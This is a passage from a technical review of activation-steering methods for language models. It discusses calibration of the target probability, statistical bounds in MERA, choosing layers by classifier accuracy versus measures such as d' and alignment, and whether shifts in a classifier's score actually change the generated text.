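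RAPTOR's reported strengths are in the direction it finds. Across six models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues found that tuning the penalty, rather than using a preset one, raised best-layer accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. RAPTOR was also 4.0 points more accurate than a classifier that uses the difference of class means. Its lead over the nonlinear xRFM is less certain. On CounterFact, RAPTOR was 1.9 points ahead at the best layer, but the lead disappeared when the researchers kept all statements about the same subject in the same part of the data.

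In the stability test, which covered 18 combinations of model and dataset, RAPTOR had a median similarity of 0.90, between the difference of means at 0.99 and xRFM at 0.70. The difference of means, the least accurate classifier, gave the most stable direction, as one would expect from a plain average.

An idealised model in the same paper helps to interpret these figures. It splits the learned weights into a part of length s along the true direction and a noise part of length n at right angles to it. Two classifiers trained on independent samples then have a cosine similarity of about

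s²/(s² + n²).

A similarity of 0.90 means the noise is one third as long as the signal, and the preset penalty's similarity of 0.81 means the noise is about half as long. The real figures make all the methods look somewhat better than they are, because any two refits shared about 80% of their examples.

The test also rescales every direction to unit length before comparing, so it doesn't measure whether ‖w‖ is stable. A refit that doubled the weights without changing their direction would get a perfect score but halve the margin for every target.

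A standard way to repair the scale after training, at least partly, is to multiply w and b by a single factor c, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. This brings the probabilities closer to observed frequencies without changing the direction or boundary. The method fails if the classifier also separates the held-out examples perfectly, because the loss then keeps falling as c grows.

### Extreme and milder targets

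Gao and colleagues' targets of 0.0001 and 0.9999 are hard to take literally. If a classifier is calibrated, its error rate equals the average probability it gives the less likely label. On the hate-speech dataset, RAPTOR's best-layer accuracy was between 74% and 79%, depending on the model. A calibrated classifier with that accuracy would give the less likely label a probability of 0.21 to 0.26 on average, and probabilities near 0.0001 should be rare. In the steering runs on that dataset, however, 35% of layer-prompt pairs were already at 0.9999 or above when the aim was to add hate, and 46% were already at 0.0001 or below when the aim was to remove it. Shifts at earlier layers may have pushed some pairs to these values, but overconfident classifiers would produce the same pattern, and the classes were separable at 26 of the 28 layers on this dataset.

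Checking a probability of 0.0001 directly would take about 30,000 held-out activations that score that low, as many as all the comments used to build LiSeCo's toxicity classifiers. This is because if n such activations include none with the toxic label, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. A researcher with 100 pairs of prompts can't distinguish 0.0001 from 0.01.

An extreme target is better read as an instruction to go far past the boundary. Each tenfold reduction in p0 lowers the target logit by about 2.3. With ‖w‖ = 0.5, a target of 0.1 puts the activation 4.4 units beyond the boundary, 0.01 puts it 9.2 units beyond, and 0.0001 puts it 18.4 units beyond. The range from 0.1 to 0.9 covers less than 9 units. Most of the strengths an operator might want to try therefore correspond to probabilities close to 0 or 1, so targets are easier to compare as logits or distances.

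Cheng and Amo Alonso provide the best evidence on milder targets. They steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters towards narrow ranges centred on values from 0.01 to 0.99, and measured the share of texts that came out toxic, negative or in English. Lowering the target p0 consistently lowered the share, but the share did not equal the target. They describe the relation as monotonic but "not identity". They report a clear separation from unsteered text for the targets near 0.01 and 0.99. The range of shares they could reach also depended on the concept. For language, it was nearly the full range from all English to all Spanish. It was narrower for sentiment and narrowest for toxicity.

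For their comparison with other methods, they used the best setting they had found, a range of 0 to 0.005. Its upper limit has a logit of −5.3, so with the same weights the target of 0.0001 would require a margin 1.7 times as long. The range is still an extreme target, and they chose it by comparing settings, as one would choose a coefficient.

The drawback of a larger margin is that every activation that moves has to move further. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the median shift was between 4 and 12 units, but the largest was 249.

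An operator can also set the end point without using a probability. Herbster and colleagues set it from the average and spread of the honest training examples. Multiplying w and b by c doesn't change where those examples lie, so this target doesn't depend on how confident the classifier is. The operator still has to choose how many standard deviations to go beyond the average, but can see whether the end point lies within the range of natural activations.

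### Choosing the threshold by measured performance

The remaining option is to try several thresholds and measure how each one affects the model's behaviour. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), a method that steers models away from wrong answers on classification questions.

MERA treats error as the concept to remove. For each training question, the researchers take the model's probabilities for the permitted labels, rescale them to sum to one, and define the error as one minus the probability of the correct label. At each layer, they then fit a linear regression that predicts the error from the activation. The regression has no sigmoid or constant term, so w·h is the predicted error. They choose the penalty on the weights by how closely the predictions match the errors on held-out questions.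 Unlike accuracy, this criterion depends on the scale of the weights.

The shift has the same closed form as before. If t is the highest predicted error that the operator allows, then

shift = ((t − w·h)/‖w‖²) w if w·h > t, and 0 otherwise.

The paper's next equation rewrites this with a multiplier of max(0, (t − w·h)/‖w‖²), which has the wrong sign because max should be min. If the predicted error is 0.8, the threshold is 0.3 and ‖w‖ = 0.5, the first formula gives −2w, which lowers the predicted error to 0.3, while the second gives zero. At a predicted error of 0.1, which needs no shift, the second gives 0.8w and raises the error to 0.3. The version for a sigmoid classifier has the same mistake and also subtracts the probability instead of the logit. The surrounding text describes the correct rule, so these look like misprints, but anyone who implements MERA from the later equations would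 steer the wrong activations in the wrong direction.

To choose t, the operator needs a calibration set of labelled questions that played no part in training. Hedström and colleagues use 250 for three tasks and 210 for the other two. They measure accuracy without steering and again with each of ten thresholds between 0 and 1. The best of ten noisy measurements tends to look better than it is, so a threshold qualifies only if it raises accuracy by more than

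b = √(log(2K/δ)/(2N)),

where K is the number of thresholds, N the number of questions and δ the accepted probability of a false result. Of the thresholds that qualify, MERA uses the one with the largest gain. If none qualifies, it abstains and leaves the model unsteered for that task.

With K = 10, δ = 0.01 and N = 250, the logarithm is log(2000) = 7.6, and

b = √(7.6/500) = 0.123.

Steering must therefore add at least 31 correct answers out of 250.

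#### Does the bound fit an accuracy difference?

The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For the average of N independent values in an interval of length R, the probability that it misses the true mean by more than b is at most 2exp(−2Nb²/R²). Sharing δ equally among the K thresholds and solving for b gives

b = R√(log(2K/δ)/(2N)).

The proof in the appendix assumes a performance measure between 0 and 1, so its range R is 1. That is right for accuracy, but the experiments apply the rule to a difference in accuracy. Each question then contributes −1 if steering makes a correct answer wrong, 0 if nothing changes, and 1 if it corrects a wrong answer. R is therefore 2, and the bound doubles to 0.247, or 62 questions out of 250. At the smaller bound of 0.123, the inequality limits the probability of a false result to 20e^(−1.9), which is about 3. Since no probability exceeds 1, the stated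 99% guarantee does not follow.

The mistake doesn't show that MERA chose bad thresholds. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case and ignores how many answers changed. If steering corrects 31 answers and spoils none, luck is a very poor explanation, and a bound that used the observed variance could accept the result. In 13 of 60 cases, the accuracy difference on the test questions exceeds even the doubled bound.

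A valid version of the rule, with the doubled bound, would need about 6,100 labelled questions to accept a measured gain as small as 5 percentage points. Hedström and colleagues suggest instead choosing the threshold on one part of the calibration set and testing only that one on the rest. Splitting 250 questions into equal halves would give a corrected bound of 0.291, which is worse than the 0.247 from testing all ten thresholds on all 250. Testing ten thresholds instead of one widens the bound less than halving the data does, because K enters the bound through a logarithm. At δ = 0.01, splitting the data in half gives a tighter bound only with more than 200 thresholds.

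#### What MERA achieved

The experiments cover six small models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama, a 2-billion Gemma and a 3-billion Qwen. The five tasks are detecting spam in text messages, classifying the sentiment of financial texts, answering yes-or-no questions about financial headlines, and answering two sets of questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, high-school and professional. The researchers read each answer in two ways, from the probabilities at the end of the prompt and from the first valid label in the generated text, giving 60 results.

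The reported score is the change in accuracy as a share of the largest possible change in that direction. If accuracy rises, the score is the gain divided by the gap between the original accuracy and 100%. If it falls, the score is the loss divided by the original accuracy, with a negative sign. A score of 1 means that all answers are now correct, and −1 means that none are.

| Task | Positive | Zero | Negative | Highest score |
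|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Spam | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.70 |
| MMLU high school | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0.33 |
| MMLU professional | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |

MERA improved 24 of the 60 results and worsened two, each by 0.01. The other 34 stayed at zero, as they would if it abstained from steering. On the exam questions, it hardly ever found a threshold that helped. Hedström and colleagues count this as a strength because the method detects when it should not steer.

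The highest scores look less impressive next to the label frequencies. Both scores of 0.87 come from spam detection, where accuracy rose from 11% and 13% to about 89%. Across the dataset, 86% of messages have the more common label, so a model that gives almost every message the same label could make the same jump by switching to the other label, without getting better at recognising spam. Similarly, on the yes-or-no task, four models that started between 33% and 45% all ended at 68% or 69%, and "No" is the correct answer 67.5% of the time. The researchers raise the possibility of calibrating with F1, a measure that takes more account of rare labels.

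Some gains are too large to come from a change of default answer. On sentiment, the instruction-tuned Qwen model's accuracy rose from 7% to 72%, while always giving the most common label would score 55%. On the high-school questions, the instruction-tuned Llama model's accuracy rose from about 20% to 46%, while always giving the most common letter would score 31%.

The paper's two full tables of MERA results also disagree in places. In one setting of the yes-or-no task, the relative score is zero but the accuracy difference is −0.04, and in one spam setting the score is zero but the gain is 0.08. Several other gains are only 0.01 to 0.06. A threshold that met the minimum of 0.123 on the calibration set could do that much worse on new questions, but this should not happen often. Both tables show the same broad pattern of large gains on three tasks and almost none on the other two.

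MERA can also calibrate a shift along another direction. When a logistic-regression classifier, the closest match to the concept classifiers used elsewhere, supplied the direction, 54 of the 60 scores were zero. Adding the same classifier's weights at full length without calibration gave scores from 0.88 down to −1, so calibration removed the large losses but also most of the gains.

Hedström and colleagues propose extending the method to toxicity and refusal. An operator would run each candidate p0 on held-out prompts, score the resulting texts for toxicity and coherence, and keep the value that works best. The scale of the weights would then hardly matter, because if a classifier's weight vector were twice as long, the search would settle on a more extreme p0. This is still a search over strengths, but it covers one number for the whole model instead of a separate coefficient for each layer.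 For MERA's short classification answers, the search took between ten minutes and an hour for each combination of model and dataset. Generating and scoring whole texts would take longer.

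## Choosing layers by classifier accuracy

After setting a target probability, the operator must choose which layers to steer. Concept classifiers are much more accurate at some layers than at others. The layer filter limits steering to layers where the classifier's accuracy on held-out data exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues offer this filter as an option to avoid steering along the weights of an unreliable classifier. Other researchers go further and steer at the layer with the most accurate classifier, assuming that the layer where a concept is easiest to detect is also the best place to change it. The evidence for using accuracy to exclude layers is much stronger than the evidence for using it to rank them.

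### The layer filter step by step

The operator carries out the first two steps once, before the model generates anything, and the other two each time the model runs.

1. Train a classifier at every layer and measure its accuracy on labelled activations kept out of training.
2. Discard the layers whose accuracy falls below the threshold.
3. Go through the remaining layers from first to last. At each one, compute the logit from the activation as it arrives, including the effects of any earlier shifts.
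4. If the activation misses the target probability, move it by the minimal-shift rule and pass the result on to the next layer.

Recomputing the logit at each layer keeps the combined shifts from overshooting the target. Suppose layers 12 and 13 have the same classifier with ‖w‖ = 0.5, the logit is 3 and the target probability is 0.01. Layer 12 needs a shift of −15.2. If the model carries that shift forward unchanged, the activation reaches layer 13 with a logit of −4.6, which is the target, so layer 13 needs no shift. Computing both strengths from an unsteered run would instead apply −15.2 twice and lower the logit to −12.2, a probability of about 0.000005. With ten such layers, the activation would move ten times as far as necessary.

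Gao and colleagues used thresholds of 0.7 for CounterFact and 0.8 for steering towards positive sentiment with STSA, a set of film-review sentences. The lower threshold for CounterFact is consistent with its concepts being harder to classify. At the best layer, RAPTOR's accuracy was 80% to 91% on CounterFact, depending on the model, and 93% to 95% on STSA.

No single accuracy threshold would suit all the datasets. On the hate-speech and Common datasets, RAPTOR's accuracy was below 80% even at the best layer of every model, so a threshold of 80% would leave no layers to steer. On STSA, the average accuracy over all layers was 88% to 93%, so the same threshold would remove few layers. It therefore makes more sense to set the threshold relative to the best accuracy achievable for the concept.

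Small test sets also make it hard for a threshold to separate layers with similar accuracy. An operator who has 100 pairs of prompts and holds out a fifth of them has 40 test examples. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy will usually fall between about 68% and 92%. Forty examples are therefore enough to reject a layer at 50%, but not to tell 80% from 85%. Testing all the layers on the same prompts makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

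The filter may also prevent some very long shifts. When a penalty keeps the weights small, a classifier that separates the classes poorly tends to have a small ‖w‖, which lengthens every shift. At ‖w‖ = 0.05, the shift of 15.2 in the example becomes 152. Gao and colleagues attribute the longest shifts in their runs to "hard" layers. If those layers are also the inaccurate ones, skipping them avoids disrupting the text with large shifts along directions that are mostly noise.

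### GCAV's sentiment test

Zhang and colleagues tested whether steering layers with more accurate classifiers gives better control over sentiment. They used GCAV-Output to steer Llama 2 7B Chat to continue the opening of a negative film review in a positive tone. They measured each layer's classifier accuracy on additional test data, then steered six groups of layers separately (0–5, 5–10, 10–15, 15–20, 20–25 and 25–30). The success rate peaked after layer 10 and then declined. Classifier accuracy rose and fell with the success rate only after the fifth layer.

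The experiment is weak support for choosing layers by accuracy. It covers one concept in one model, and the earliest group of layers doesn't fit the pattern. In the other five groups, the success rate peaks near the middle of the network, so anything else that peaks there would also match it. The experiment also steers about six layers at once, so it doesn't show which of them caused the effect.

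### What has to be true for accuracy to work

The argument for choosing layers by accuracy has three premises:

- The concept is readable at this layer.
- Later layers use what the classifier reads.
- Enough layers remain for the change to take effect.

Accuracy measures only readability, but it can still be a good guide if readable layers usually meet the other two conditions. Researchers published several tests of this in 2026.

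### Readability barely changes after the early layers

Sadeghi and Becker tested readability and steering at ten depths, from one eighth to seven eighths of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They measured readability by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept gets a higher score than a random example without it. AUROC is 0.5 at chance and 1 at perfect separation.

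They steered by adding the difference of class means at one layer, scaled to a tenth of the activation's length (a hundredth in Gemma). They then measured the change in the model's preference for true answers over the best false one, or for positive words over negative ones. The table gives some of the results for Llama. The two steering columns use different units, so values are comparable only within a column.

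| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.957 | 0.228 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

In layers at least three eighths of the way through the network, the classifier's AUROC varied by at most 0.04 for any model and concept, but the effect of steering varied far more. In Llama, the effect on truthfulness fell from 0.455 at layer 10 to 0.011 at layer 28, while AUROC fell only from 0.946 to 0.937. The classifier can read the concept from almost all of the upper layers, so its accuracy can't be used to rank them for steering.

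A threshold can't separate the layers that steer well from those that don't here either. Layer 10 steers truthfulness best, but its AUROC is slightly lower than layer 20's, so any threshold that keeps layer 10 also keeps layer 20, where the effect is only a seventh as large.

The results at layer 28 also show that the right layer depends on the concept. Steering there is nearly useless for truthfulness but gives the largest sentiment effect of the ten layers. This may be partly due to how Sadeghi and Becker measured the effects. Steering at a late layer can directly raise the probability of positive words, whereas the preference for a true answer depends on what the model computes about the question. This explanation is a guess, since they did not test it.

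The same relative push changed Llama's predictions on neutral text about 15 times as much at layer 28 as at layer 4, so weaker pushes don't explain the weak truthfulness effects in the upper layers. The bigger limitation is that these effects come from steering along the difference of means, and a shift along the classifier weights might work best at a different layer.

The same experiments show that layers should be filtered by the accuracy of the best classifier direction rather than that of the steering vector. At layer 21 of Gemma, the best classifier direction reached an AUROC of 0.97 for truthfulness, while the difference of means reached only 0.60. Steering truthfulness along the difference of means still worked better there than at any other layer tested, so filtering by the steering vector's own accuracy would have excluded the best layer.

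### Readable information that the model may not use

A model can hold information it doesn't need. For example, a speech recogniser's activations show whether the speaker is a man or a woman, but the words to be written down are the same either way. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tested whether this kind of information could help reduce transcription errors in three 24-layer recognisers, Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2.

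They steered recordings from a group with more errors towards a group with fewer, for example from teenagers towards people in their forties. In several configurations, they ranked the layers twice, by classifier accuracy and by the largest reduction in errors at any steering strength. They computed the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

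For speaker sex in Whisper, steering along the difference of means gave a correlation of 0.004. The classifier was most accurate at layer 9, but steering helped most at layer 23. Using the classifier weights as the direction gave a correlation of −0.29, which could easily be chance. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 with the difference of means, and the most accurate layer, 13, was next to the best steering layer, 12. A test of age on a second set of recordings, with classifier weights as the direction, gave a correlation of 0.51.

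Bourrel and colleagues conclude that accuracy can narrow the search in some settings but gives no rule that holds across models. The zero correlation is weaker evidence against using accuracy than it looks, because Whisper's error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points before steering. Steering could gain little at any layer, so which layer did best may have been largely random. HuBERT's error rates for the two age groups differed by 9.9 points, so a real pattern could show more easily.

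Even so, none of the 22 settings they selected for a closer test reduced errors by as much as 0.7 points. They chose those settings after exploratory searches, which tends to make results look better than they are. The experiments are stronger evidence that steering can have little effect on an attribute that a classifier reads well than that classifier accuracy and steering are unrelated across layers.

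### Layers that come too late

The final layer is the extreme case of too little remaining depth, because no later layer can process a shift made there. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) found a model in which the emotion classifier worked best at that layer. They steered three omni-modal models, which take text, audio and images as input, towards joy, anger or sadness at one layer at a time. A separate classifier then scored the emotion of the generated text. This took 16,800 texts for Qwen2.5-Omni alone.

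| Model | Layers | Most readable layer (relative depth) | Best steering layer (relative depth) | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

Wang and colleagues count layers from 0, so layer 27 is the last one in Qwen. The most readable layer ranged from 0.29 to 1.00 of the model's depth, while the best steering layer stayed between 0.48 and 0.74. They had decided in advance to call reading and steering dissociated if the correlation was below 0.30 or the two peaks were at least five layers apart. In all three models, the peaks were at least five layers apart, but the correlation was not below 0.30.

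Those correlations of 0.36 to 0.55 matter for the layer filter because they mean that more readable layers tended to steer somewhat better. The distance between the peaks exaggerates the conflict between readability and steering. In Qwen, readability peaked at layer 27 but had already reached 95% of its maximum by layer 20, the best layer for steering, so a threshold at 95% of the maximum would have kept layer 20.

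The measure of readability also differs from the one used in a layer filter. For Qwen, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on audio or images and tested them on text. At best, these classifiers identified the correct emotion out of five about 56% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A classifier trained and tested on text could be most accurate at a different layer.

The paper's headline figure is a 26-fold difference in steering effect. Shifts at four middle layers raised the average joy score by 0.55, while one shift at layer 27, the last layer, raised it by 0.02. A single shift at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, about seven times as much as the shift at layer 27. Neither ratio is precise, because the effect at layer 27 was no larger than that of a random direction. It is safer to conclude that steering at the last layer had no measurable effect.

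To find the reason, Wang and colleagues converted each layer's activation directly into word probabilities, as if it were the final layer's. The target emotion word typically entered the 50 most likely words at layer 23, and the choice of word appeared fixed from there on. Steering worked best a few layers earlier and had almost no effect at layers 25 to 27.

They then turned readability and remaining depth into a formula for the steering effect at layer L:

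effect ∝ max(0, accuracy(L) − θ) × max(0, L_max − L − τ),

where L_max is the last layer, θ is a minimum accuracy and τ is a minimum number of remaining layers. The first factor works like a layer filter that also rewards extra accuracy. The second favours early layers because more of the network follows them.

With θ and τ fitted separately to each model, the formula predicted the peak layer correctly in Qwen and missed it by one layer in Phi-4. In MiniCPM, it predicted layer 10, but the measured peak was at layer 19. Two adjustable numbers per model make it easy to match one peak, so the successes are weak evidence for the formula, and the failure suggests that readability and remaining depth are not enough to predict the best layer. MiniCPM is a difficult test, though, because steering four of its layers towards joy had almost no effect, and its measured peak may be only the largest of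 several very small effects.

Wang and colleagues recommend steering between about 0.5 and 0.75 of the model's depth instead of relying on classifier accuracy. Sadeghi and Becker's results don't fit that range. In Llama, truthfulness responded most at 0.31 of the depth. In Qwen3.5, the effect on sentiment was still growing at 0.875, the deepest point tested. A fixed range may be a reasonable place to start searching, but it doesn't hold for every concept.

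Having many layers left after the steered one isn't sufficient either, because later layers can cancel the shift. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes steering with classifier weights at layer 9, where the classifiers for all the concepts were close to their highest accuracy, but the model's behaviour did not change. When the researchers steered a range of layers, the shift lasted to the output.

### Predictors other than accuracy

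If classifier accuracy can't be used to rank the layers, another measurement of the same activations might work. Two studies from 2026 report promising results with measures computed before any steering run.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, use a statistic called d', which Braun had used to predict how well a behaviour can be steered at one fixed layer. They project the training activations onto the line through the two class means. Then

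d' = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √((var⁺ + var⁻)/2),

where the means and variances are those of the projected positive and negative examples. If the class means are 2 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5, d' is 4.

Accuracy stops rising once the classes no longer overlap, but d' continues to grow as they move apart. If each class follows a bell curve with the same spread, a cut-off halfway between the means classifies 84% of examples correctly at d' = 2, 93% at d' = 3, 99.4% at d' = 5 and almost 100% at d' = 10. A test on 50 examples would usually give 100% accuracy at both d' = 5 and d' = 10. This matters in practice because, for three of the five behaviours studied, the highest d' in each model was roughly between 5 and 10.

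Classifier accuracy and d' also measure class separation along different directions. Accuracy uses the best direction that training can find, while d' uses the vector the operator will add, if that vector is the difference of means.

Hundia and colleagues tested d' on multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy and preferring immediate rewards, in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. A full search covered 22 layers at five strengths each, or 110 steered runs. Steering only at the layer with the highest d' took 5 runs and recovered a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the three layers with the highest d' and keeping the best took 15 runs and recovered 97%.

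When the models wrote free text instead of choosing an answer, the result depended on how the researchers built the steering vector.

| Activations used for the vector | Recovered with one layer | Recovered with three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

These are medians, and individual cases could be much worse. With vectors from the last token of the prompt, steering Llama towards hallucination scored 0.44 at the layer with the highest d', 0.60 at the best of three layers and 0.97 at the best layer overall.

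Sadeghi and Becker's result for Gemma suggests how d' can be a poor guide to choosing a layer. Truthfulness steering worked best at a layer where the AUROC along the difference of means was 0.60, which corresponds to a d' of only about 0.34 under the bell-curve assumption. They built the steering vector from the last token of each text, much like the least reliable option in the table.

The percentages for d' are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Hundia and colleagues used d' to rank only layers 10 to 31, because earlier work had found weak steering outside the middle of the network. That range already excluded many poor layers. They compared d' with a full search, but not with classifier accuracy or three layers picked at random from the same range. If steering works well at many of these 22 layers, a random choice would also recover much of the improvement.

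Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, measure how similar a concept's direction is across examples. They use five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction to show the concept and one to show its opposite. They run each of 100 questions with both instructions in a pair and subtract one activation from the other at the last token of the prompt, which gives 500 difference vectors at each layer. The prompt-boundary alignment is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these vectors.

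A layer can have perfect accuracy and almost no alignment, because a classifier can rely on one coordinate that changes the same way in every example, while alignment also depends on the coordinates that change differently. Suppose the activation without the concept is always (0, 0), and the activation with it is (1, 5) for half the questions and (1, −5) for the other half. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is always correct. But the two kinds of difference vector have a cosine of −0.92, and the average over all pairs is about 0.04. Adding the average difference, (1, 0), would give an activation that the model doesn't produce for either kind of question.

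Robertson and colleagues used alignment to narrow an automatic search over layers and strengths for 20 concepts in three models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. Restricting the search from all layers to the 15 with the highest alignment reduced the average number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2, and hardly changed the final score on average.

The restriction noticeably hurt steering for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. These failures occurred mainly where the pattern of alignment across layers differed between the end of the prompt and the response. An operator can check for this difference before the search and allow more layers if it appears.

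Fifteen layers is still a lot to choose from. It is less than a fifth of the 80 layers in the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, but more than half of the 26 in the smallest, Gemma 2 2B. Alignment therefore worked much like a layer filter, removing poor candidates before a trial-and-error search.

*TopoSteer* (2026) proposes another geometric score that needs no trial runs. In its example with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering early layers changed almost nothing, steering layer 15 improved performance, and steering some other layers made it worse than it was without steering.

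### Excluding layers and choosing among the rest

The layer filter works best in the early part of the network, where readability is still rising. For truthfulness in Llama, the threshold determines whether the filter removes layer 4, where steering did nothing useful. The AUROC at that layer was 0.886, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 80% if the scores follow bell curves. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore keep the layer, while 0.84 would remove it and keep the other nine layers that Sadeghi and Becker tested.

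Layer 28 is one of those nine, with an estimated accuracy of 86%, but steering there had almost no effect. A threshold high enough to exclude it would also exclude layer 8, at 85%, where steering worked well. The filter can remove layers where the concept isn't yet readable, but not layers where the concept is readable and a shift comes too late to have much effect.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) picks the three layers where accuracy rises most from the previous layer, on the reasoning that the model has just added a lot of information about the emotion there. This avoids choosing among layers with nearly equal accuracy, but the paper calls it a heuristic that is not fully optimised. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses classifier performance to choose the layer for detecting a behaviour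 and selects the layers for steering separately.

To find the best layer, an operator has to steer at several candidates and score the text. Accuracy can rule out some early layers, and d' or alignment may shorten the list further, though neither study of those measures compared them with accuracy on the same task. The minimal-shift rule usually steers several layers, and the best set need not consist of the best single layers. Wang and colleagues tried twelve pairs of layers in Qwen. For joy, eight pairs had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. For sadness, six pairs did worse than the strongest single layer. Steering every layer that passes the filter can also make the text incoherent. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* reports that steering a large fraction of the layers in an 80-layer model always did so.

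## Whether the output follows the classifier

The minimal-shift rule would bring even a classifier fitted to random labels to its target at every steered layer, so a classifier success rate of 100% doesn't show whether the text changed. That depends on whether the model's later layers use the same information as the classifier, which the rule doesn't check.

### How the score can change without the text

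A classifier learns from unaltered activations, in which several features usually change together. Suppose that one coordinate, x, reflects how positive the wording of the prompt is, and another, y, determines how positive the reply will be. Both average 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. Within each class, x has a standard deviation of 0.5 and y has one of 2. If the coordinates vary independently within each class and follow bell curves, the best classifier has the logit

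g = 8x + 0.5y,

because it divides each difference between the class averages by the variance. An average negative example, at (−1, −1), has a logit of −8.5 and a probability of 0.0002. To reach 0.9999, the minimal-shift rule moves it 2.2 units, to about (1.2, −0.86). The classifier's verdict has reversed completely, but y has covered only 7% of the distance between the classes, so the reply would hardly change.

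The classifier is right to use x, which is the better evidence in natural activations. x stops being evidence only when an operator changes it without changing y. *Representation Without Control* (2026) uses the word "epiphenomenal" for information that is present in the activations but has no causal connection to the output.

In real models, the best direction for steering a concept often differs from the best direction for classifying it. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best steering direction was closer to the difference of class means than the best classifying direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In all six of their main tests, they could also predict the best steering directions by assuming that only the part of a shift along the difference of means changes behaviour.

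Under that assumption, a shift can meet the classifier's target and still achieve little. Let c be the cosine between the classifier's weights and the difference of means. If meeting the target takes a shift of length d along the weights, that shift moves the activation cd along the difference of means. Steering along the difference of means instead takes a shift of d/c to meet the same target, so the first shift produces c² times as much useful movement as the second. With the cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 that Sadeghi and Becker measured, this is between 6% and 21%, although the classifier gives both activations the same probability. The comparison favours the difference of means because it ignores that the longer shift would disturb the model more. At equal side effects the gap was smaller, and for sentiment it disappeared.

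Using a different direction doesn't always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests seven directions for making a model's answers correct more often, including the classifier's weights, the difference between the average states for good and bad answers, and the outputs of three trained adapters. The text changed, but no direction consistently improved success on held-out questions. One adapter earned a higher reward during training but did no better on 12 new tasks than a random direction of the same size. These evaluations are small, so they could have missed a modest effect.

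*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) did find an effect in a larger test of the same concept, correctness. It fitted a direction on 200 questions and steered Qwen2-7B on 617 others. Going from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one changed the result by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for one perpendicular to the learned direction. In its wider test of six models, the paper describes the direction as coming from partial least squares. With two classes, the simplest form of that method gives the difference of means, so the result may not be much evidence about logistic-regression weights.

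### RAPTOR's steering experiment

Gao and colleagues give the most detailed record of the minimal-shift rule in use. They steered towards and away from a concept on four datasets. The number of layer-prompt pairs corresponds to 64 prompts in each setting. Every steered activation met its target classifier probability of 0.9999 or 0.0001.

| Dataset and direction | Pairs that needed a shift | Median strength | 90th percentile | Largest strength (layer) |
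|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, away from truth | 83% | 10.5 | 66.5 | 97.5 (25) |
| CounterFact, towards truth | 56% | 6.9 | 59.3 | 81.5 (23) |
| Hate speech, towards | 65% | 6.8 | 49.0 | 67.5 (22) |
| Hate speech, away | 54% | 4.7 | 24.5 | 249 (26) |
| Sarcasm, towards | 72% | 8.8 | 28.0 | 143 (25) |
| Sarcasm, away | 63% | 6.2 | 30.8 | 211 (26) |
| Film reviews, towards negative | 62% | 3.6 | 21.3 | 184 (25) |
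| Film reviews, towards positive | 79% | 12.4 | 29.3 | 130 (26) |

The largest strength was 9 to 53 times the median, depending on the setting. It always occurred in the last five steered layers (22 to 26). In every dataset, it was larger when steering away from the concept than toward it.

The layer-by-layer figures suggest that the extreme strengths come from layers that are hard to steer, rather than from a few odd prompts. In six of the eight settings, the median strength at the most extreme layer equals the maximum, so at least half of the shifts there were as long as the longest one. Very small classifier weights would produce this pattern, though this is a guess about the cause. An activation at logit 0 needs a shift of 9.2/‖w‖ to reach a probability of 0.0001, or 249 if ‖w‖ is 0.037. With weights that small, most prompts would have similar logits and get similar shifts. Because activations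 in late layers are often longer, 249 units may also be a smaller relative change than it looks.

The layer filter did not prevent these shifts, because the late layers with the longest shifts passed the accuracy test. Gao and colleagues applied the filter in three settings. It removed layers 1 to 8 for CounterFact and layers 1 and 2 for positive film reviews.

#### The printed examples

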